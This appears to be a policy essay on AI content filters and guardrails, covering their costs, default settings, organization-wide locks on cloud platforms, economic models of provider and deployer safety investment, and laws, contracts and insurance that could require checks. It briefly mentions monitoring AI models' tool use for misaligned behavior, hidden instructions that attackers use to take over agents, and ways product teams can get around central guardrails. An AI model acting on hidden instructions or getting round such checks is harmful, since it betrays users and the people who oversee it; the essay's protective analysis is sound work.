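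We shouldn't expect every filter to become this cheap or accurate. Requests for help with weapons are a narrow category, while a filter for hate or medical misinformation must classify many more borderline cases. The overhead would also be a larger share of the cost of running a small model, since the second classifier doesn't get cheaper when the model it protects is smaller. Some checks remain expensive. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra models outside the company for misaligned behavior, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

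A probe also needs access to the model's internal computations, so only a company that runs the model can use one. Google DeepMind has put probes on Gemini to catch help with cyberattacks. A deployer that calls Gemini over the internet can't build its own probe, and neither can AWS when it sells checks for models it doesn't host. So the cheapest checks are available mainly to companies that can include them in the model's price.

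### Bundled prices, free checks and discounts

When a filter is bundled into the model's price, deployers have no reason to cut it when they review their bills, and a low overhead makes bundling affordable. If a 1% overhead applied to Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic passed it on in full, a million exchanges would cost about $52 more, compared with $450 for Bedrock's filter. The comparison is loose because the two filters detect different things and the $450 is what Amazon charges, not what its filter costs to run.

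Making an opt-in filter free would probably increase its use much less than turning it on by default, as Microsoft found with multi-factor authentication. AWS could refute this prediction by publishing figures that show a jump in guardrail use after its December 2024 price cut. A provider that wants to spend money to increase adoption would do better to change the default as well.

A provider that offers a discount for keeping the filter on should tie it to the share of requests that the filter screens at a stated threshold, so that deployers can't claim it with the loosest setting. The discount might also work better if it went to the agencies and software companies that build chatbots for hundreds of small businesses, much as the Dutch registry paid registrars. One agency could turn on the filter for all its clients, many of whom would never have looked at the setting. The registry is again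 only an analogy, and no AI provider seems to have tried this.

### Approvals and exemptions that expire

Microsoft requires customers to get approval before removing Azure's harm filters, which stops an engineer from removing them in a hurry. This is the strongest protection among the checks that deployers can remove at all. But in December 2025 new customers had no way to apply, so even a clinic with a good reason to remove the filters had to keep them, and had a reason to leave Azure.

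A better rule would exempt a named product and end the exemption after, say, six months unless somebody renews it. The deployer would then have to reconsider the exemption, perhaps after the provider had fixed the false blocks. The weakness of this approach is that the provider can keep moving the deadline, as Snowflake did with its exemption for outside analysis programs. The provider would also have to avoid breaking the product when the filter returned, so it could first run the filter for a week without blocking anything and send the deployer a list of what the filter would have blocked.

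Companies could apply the same rule internally. Microsoft lets administrators exempt particular model deployments from a company's filter policy and suggests doing so for test systems and for older products that can't meet new requirements. Its instructions don't mention an end date, so an administrator who grants an exemption should probably choose one and put it in a calendar.

### Locks for a whole organization

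All three large cloud platforms let a central team set minimum filters for the rest of the company, but only Amazon's version prevents other teams from bypassing them.

| Platform | What the central team can set | Whether a product team can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A guardrail on every request from the company's accounts | No, unless the central team leaves out a model or some of the text |
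| Microsoft Azure | Minimum filter levels for each deployment | Yes, though the violation appears in a report |
| Google Cloud | "Floor settings" for prompts, answers and agents' tools | Yes, if the team has permission to edit its project's floor settings |

On Bedrock, member accounts can't modify the central guardrail, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. If the central team names the wrong guardrail in its policy, the safeguards don't run, but the models stop working too, so somebody will notice. The central team can choose which models to include, but if it lists them by name, models added later may not be covered. It can also limit checks to the text that product teams have marked, which lets a product team reduce its own coverage. AWS recommends checking everything unless the company trusts its teams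 to mark the right text.

AWS charges for each enforced guardrail. A product team that already has its own content filter would apparently pay for both that filter and the company-wide guardrail, about $900 per million exchanges in the earlier example. This gives the team a reason to drop its own filter, which may be the stricter one. A central team could prevent this by paying for the company-wide guardrail from its own budget.

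Microsoft's version is weaker than its description suggests. Microsoft describes its four built-in content filtering policies, all still in preview, as a way to "mandate" minimum levels, but the only effects listed for them are "Audit" and "Disabled". Several neighboring policies, such as the one on network access, also offer "Deny", which can block a setting. The filter policies show an administrator which deployments fall short, and somebody then has to fix them. This still eliminates one of the conditions for trouble, because turning off a filter no longer goes unrecorded.

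Google's floor settings belong to Model Armor, its service for screening AI traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project can inherit the company's settings, replace them with its own, or disable them. When settings conflict, the ones closest to the project apply, though a central team would want the opposite. Only people with a particular administrator role can change the settings, so a company could largely prevent product teams from doing so by withholding that role.

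### Flagging without blocking

Azure and Model Armor, like Bedrock, let a filter flag content without blocking it. Switching to flagging is a better response to an angry customer than removing the filter. But for Azure's four harm filters, deployers need the same approval to switch to flagging as to turn the filters off, so flagging isn't available as an easier first step.

A filter in this mode prevents harm only if someone reads the records and acts on them, so the mode needs an end date as much as an exemption does.

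A filter that flags requests without blocking them may be most useful as a default. Google could run Gemini's filters this way for new customers and send each one a monthly count of flagged requests. Deployers would learn how often their users ask for something harmful, which most of them now have to guess, and no user would see a false block. Google would pay for some extra computing, and some customers would object to having their traffic analyzed. The idea would have failed if deployers who received the counts turned on blocking no more often than those who didn't.

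### Objections to bundles and strict defaults

Bundling a filter into a model's price hides what the filter costs and charges companies that don't need it. A company that uses a model only to sort its own invoices, for example, gets almost no benefit from the filter. That unneeded charge is a strong argument against bundling at Bedrock's rates if the company uses a very cheap model, but it hardly matters if the overhead is 1%. Providers could also publish the filter's cost and still not let customers remove it.

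Despite that objection, bundling gives the provider a reason to reduce waste, because the provider pays for it. Anthropic had to supply the computing power for its first classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues say the cost limited how widely the company could use them. Anthropic then cut the overhead by more than 95%. A provider that sells a filter by the unit earns more when customers run more checks, so it has less reason to make checks unnecessary. But a provider that bundles a filter could save money by making it worse, and customers might not notice.

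The objection that one default suits few uses is harder to answer. A setting that allows a nurse's questions is too loose for a children's tutor. Providers could avoid a single default by asking each deployer to describe its product and pick a filter level before its first request goes through. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, almost as many people agreed to donate when they had to choose as when donation was the default. Companies may choose differently, especially if the filter costs extra.

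Providers can also improve the classifier so that a strict setting suits more uses. After Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, they downgraded 85% fewer responses to biology questions in the company's own tests, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report. Requests about specialist biology research and drug development were still restricted, so experts in those fields benefited less than other customers.

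Strict settings can also drive customers away. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a vendor now sells a model without many of the usual safeguards to developers annoyed by refusals. Nobody has published figures on how many deployers leave a provider for this reason. Deployers who leave lose every check the provider runs, including those against the worst content, whereas an approved exemption from one filter would have left the others in place. Providers with strict defaults therefore need an approval process that a small company with a legitimate use can complete in days.

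## Requiring checks by law, contract or insurance

A discount or a strict default still lets a deployer go without a filter, and some will if most of the harm falls on other people. A mandate from a legislature, a provider's contract or an insurer removes that option. The duty can be placed on the provider or the deployer. The provider runs the classifier and can see how often it fails, while the deployer knows who its users are and how much harm a false block does. Two economic models of where to place the duty give different results on whether a weak rule can do harm.

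### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. They correspond roughly to a provider and a deployer. The regulator first announces the minimum level of safety, if there is one. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the provider builds in some safety, and the deployer can add more. Safer products earn more, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

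In the simplest version, x is the level of safety the provider builds, y is the final level, and revenue equals y. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Provider: y/2 − x²

Deployer: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to the product's safety level regardless of how much the provider has done, because adding more would cost the deployer more than its half of the extra revenue. If the provider cuts its own safety work, the final product becomes less safe by the same amount and earns less. The provider therefore also adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

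Suppose the regulator requires deployers to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level. The provider can then build in no safety at all, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 by itself. The deployer still makes a tiny profit, so it doesn't withdraw.

| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
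| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple. In the proof by Laufer and colleagues, the companies negotiate the split after the rule is announced. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue, and the product still ends up at 0.49. They also prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for deployers will backfire. With the equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but if it applies only to the deployer, the provider can take all of the deployer's profit.

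The outcome in the last row of the table is better for everyone, but the companies wouldn't reach it on their own, because once one had invested more, the other would gain by cutting back. Requiring a minimum level of investment from both companies prevents this.

### Why Tsoy finds no backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each deployer then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. Only deployers face fines or lose reputation when accidents happen.

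The provider has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay more for a safer model. But it gets only part of the benefit when it negotiates fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. Deployers tend to spend more than is best for the industry's total profit, because a safer company takes customers from its rivals.

In this model, a rule for deployers has no effect if it requires less total safety work than they would reach anyway. Each deployer adds to the provider's safety work until any further work would cost more than it saves in accidents. Suppose a deployer reaches that point at 100 units. It adds 60 units if the provider supplies 40, and 30 if the provider supplies 70. A legal minimum of 90 for the total changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 raises the total to at least 120.

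Strict minimums reduce profits and could lead deployers to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market. But a moderate minimum for the provider can raise the industry's total profit, because it makes up for the investment that the fee negotiations discouraged.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The quadratic costs seem to matter most because they lead the deployer to add the same amount of safety whatever the provider does. Without a rule, a provider that cuts back therefore has a less safe product to sell, and a legal minimum protects it from that consequence. In Tsoy's model, the deployer would make up the shortfall even without a rule. Timing probably matters too, since Tsoy's provider has to negotiate a fee for what it has already built, whereas the provider in the earlier model can cut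 back after the revenue split is settled.

Google's decision to turn Gemini's filters off by default would be a good test of whether deployers behave as Tsoy or as Laufer and colleagues assume. Under Tsoy's assumption, deployers who needed the filters turned them back on, whereas under Laufer and colleagues' assumption, many products lost a layer of protection. Research on defaults makes the second outcome more likely for deployers who never looked at the setting, but Google doesn't appear to have published figures on how many turned the filters back on.

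### Per-token and subscription fees

Tsoy compares two ways of charging for the model. With a per-token fee, the provider adds a markup to every token. This raises the cost of each sale, so deployers sell less and use the model less. With a subscription fee, deployers pay the running cost of each token plus a fixed sum, and the fixed sum doesn't affect how much they sell. The provider earns more from subscriptions, so it invests more in safety.

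With ten deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that per-token fees bring the provider about 81% of what subscriptions would, before subtracting its own safety spending. But the provider's extra investment in safety makes the final product safer only if it raises safety past the deployers' target, because below that point deployers respond by adding less themselves.

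These fees are for the model, not for a separate filter, so a deployer that pays per token for the model doesn't reduce that charge by turning the filter off.

Neither model directly covers a deployer turning off a filter, because in both a deployer can add to the provider's safety work but can't remove any of it. Both treat safety as something a company pays for in advance, while a metered filter costs more as traffic grows. They also leave out false blocks and default settings, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. The models still suggest a risk in rules that bind only deployers. If every deployer had to run some filter, a provider might spend less on training its model to refuse harmful requests.

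### What the law required in December 2026

Few laws require a deployer to run a particular filter. The table lists the main duties in the European Union and the United States that could affect AI safety checks.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Companies that offer companion chatbots | A published protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm | January 1, 2026 |
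| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Mainly companies that put AI systems on the market | Safeguards against sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring and record keeping | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Secure default settings | December 11, 2027 |
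| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large AI developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in the other two states |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the EU's most detailed duties for deployers. They must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the instructions require a safety filter, a deployer that turns it off would therefore probably break the law. How much protection this gives depends on what the provider writes in the instructions.

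These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they now apply from December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that they gave more time without fixing the overregulation of high-risk systems. Even after the delay, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by late October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

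Most customer-service chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so Article 26 won't apply to them. Companies do have to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, and the EU did not postpone that duty. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes it as a duty of deployers, but *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists it as one for providers. Both can be right, because the Act uses "provider" more broadly than the industry does. A bank that launches a chatbot under its own name can be a provider in EU law even if it uses OpenAI's model.

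That broad definition matters for the EU's new bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company may not market a system that could foreseeably produce such material unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it. The EU gives refusal training, guardrails and content filters as examples, and expects the measures to keep up with the state of the art. A company that only uses the system breaks the ban if it sets out to make such material, but not if the system produces some by accident. A start-up that launches an image app under its own name may count as the company marketing it. In that case, if it turned off the filter for sexual content, it would need other safeguards that work.

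The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults. It will require manufacturers to sell software and connected devices with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Because the Act concerns cybersecurity, it wouldn't require a hate speech filter, but it might require a detector for hidden instructions, which attackers can use to take over an agent. The Act also generally excludes services that customers reach only over the internet, which is how most deployers use a model.

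California's companion-chatbot law deals more directly with what a chatbot outputs. It applies to chatbots designed to meet a user's social needs and excludes ordinary customer-service bots. The company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and, for users it knows are minors, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require a particular filter, so a company using Gemini could rely on its own classifier and leave Google's off. But a company that accepted Google's default and did nothing else would be breaking the law.

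The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would impose nothing on a furniture retailer, but they could affect the checks it receives. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises in its framework to run a classifier risks a fine if it quietly drops it. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning practices into legal requirements.

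### Requirements in contracts

Providers can impose duties on deployers much faster than legislatures can. Every large provider has a usage policy that customers accept with the contract. These policies mostly forbid or restrict particular uses and let customers decide which filters to run, but some require a check. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required a qualified professional to review a model's advice in fields such as law and health care before consumers received it.

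A provider can often see from its own records whether a filter is running, and it can enforce its policy by suspending a customer. But it loses revenue when it does, so it may be reluctant to act against a large customer. A deployer that runs a downloaded model may have agreed to a license with similar rules, but the model's developer can't see what the deployer does.

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft will defend a customer sued over copyrighted material in a model's output, and pay any resulting judgment or settlement, if the customer kept the required safeguards in place. For some uses, these include detectors for protected text or code. A company with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 million claim would lose protection worth about $1,000 a year by turning off a required detector.

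This arrangement gives both sides a reason to care whether the detector works, because Microsoft pays if it fails. It doesn't extend to the filters against hate or self-harm, where the victims are usually people other than the deployer and Microsoft has made no comparable promise. A provider could also cover some of a deployer's other legal costs if the deployer kept the provider's harm filters on. That would be expensive for the provider unless the filters worked well.

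### Exclusions and conditions in insurance

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI.

An insurance exclusion can make a filter more attractive without requiring one. A deployer without insurance pays all of any successful claim, which raises *s* in the deployer's rule. Insurance without conditions lowers *s*, because the insurer pays for harm that a filter might have prevented. The exclusion works only if the deployer knows about it and has enough money for a large claim to matter.

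Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, certifies AI agents against its own standard, which includes safeguards against harmful outputs and outside testing. Such an insurer could charge lower premiums to companies that keep a filter on, but it would need to check that they do. Travelers discovered a gap in a customer's multi-factor login only after an attack. Monthly records sent directly by the provider would be more reliable than a box ticked on an application form. No insurer seems to have published claims data showing whether such conditions reduce harm from AI, and the market may be too new to produce any.

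### Three kinds of duty

A legislature could require deployers to run a named filter at a stated strictness. It could instead require a result, such as a low rate of harmful answers, and let them decide how to achieve it. Or it could make them pay for harm after it happens.

In theory, liability can lead a deployer to keep a safety check even if most victims recover nothing. The deployer in the earlier example would keep its filter if one victim in 23 recovered the full loss. But some victims never learn that an AI system contributed to their loss, and others can't prove it because nobody kept a record. A firm with $50,000 in assets also can't pay a $5 million judgment, so the largest risks hardly affect its decision.

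In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider left safety investment unchanged, because the provider passed the cost on through its fees. But this version of the model assumes the provider can negotiate over each deployer's safety work. A provider with thousands of small customers can't do that, so who is liable probably matters more in practice than in the model.

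### Compliance on paper

A rule requiring a named filter would have to specify a threshold and a share of traffic, as a discount would. Even then, a deployer could filter one product and forget another, as financial companies did with multi-factor login. The provider could confirm compliance from its logs, which is more reliable than a certificate signed by an executive, but it couldn't do this for deployers that run downloaded models on their own machines.

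A company can also game a required result by choosing an easy test. If the law allowed one harmful answer per 100,000 requests, a company would need about 300,000 requests with no harmful answers to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. A regulator might therefore accept a much smaller test that uses prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but the company's score would then depend on who wrote the prompts. An independent tester could keep them secret and change them regularly, though somebody would have to pay for the work.

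Liability leaves less room for token compliance, since a certificate doesn't undo the harm. But companies may still collect paperwork to show a court that they were careful, and a court can't easily tell from the paperwork whether anyone acted on it.

### Costs for small firms

The fee is rarely a problem for small firms. For 10,000 requests a month, Bedrock charges $4.50, far less than a lawyer would charge for an hour spent finding out whether the rule applies. Proving a required result is harder, because at that volume a firm would need 30 months to collect 300,000 real requests. Small firms would therefore do better if the provider tested a filter once and let all its customers rely on the results.

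The European Union lets small and medium-sized companies use simplified documents for high-risk AI systems and scale their quality management to their size, but it still expects the same level of protection. This lowers the cost of proving that a system is safe without lowering the cost of making it safe.

Liability costs a small firm nothing until something goes wrong, so it is the cheapest option for a harmless business. It is also the least effective option for a reckless business with few assets to lose. Compulsory insurance would partly correct that weakness if insurers were willing to sell it at a price small firms could afford.

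### Harmless uses that need an unfiltered model

If a rule required Azure's default filters everywhere, they would block some patients' questions about vaccines and some clinicians' therapy transcripts. Researchers who build safety filters also need models that can produce the kind of text the filters should catch. A rule that requires a specific filter therefore needs exemptions, and someone has to decide on them quickly.

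A rule that requires a result gives such users more freedom if it concerns harm to people, but hardly any if it bans a subject, because a transcript that mentions suicide would count as a violation even in a therapist's private records. The EU's new bans largely avoid this problem because they target material that very few lawful products need and still allow lawful uses of an unsafe system. The case for a strict rule is strongest for such material and weaker for hate speech or medical advice, where the same words can help one user and harm another.

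Supporters of liability can reply that it needs no list of exemptions, because a clinic that knows its patients can turn off the filter and accept the risk. But a patient who gets no answer is much less likely to sue than one who gets a bad answer, so fear of lawsuits could make deployers filter too much, rather than too little as they do when the harm falls on others.

### Checks that go out of date

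A law that requires a specific safety check can remain in force after the reasons for choosing that check no longer apply. If a government had required in 2025 that a human approve every action by a coding agent, companies would still have to use permission prompts, even though Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as one side of a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

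Article 26 could cause a mild version of the same problem. It requires competent human overseers but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A deployer could meet that duty with an attentive expert who reads a few important decisions, or with a trained employee who approves hundreds of requests a day.

Legislators can refer to the state of the art instead of naming a technology, as the EU does in its bans on intimate images. Companies then have to guess what the law requires until someone defines the term. The EU expected standards bodies to do that for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. A regulator could instead publish a list of accepted filters, retest them every year, and give deployers six months to replace any that fail.

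Liability can adapt without new legislation, because a court can ask what a careful company would have done at the time. But a case may take years, and the filter in dispute may be obsolete before the judgment. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do. If most of them leave the filter off because that is the default, a deployer without one could argue that it was as careful as most of the industry.
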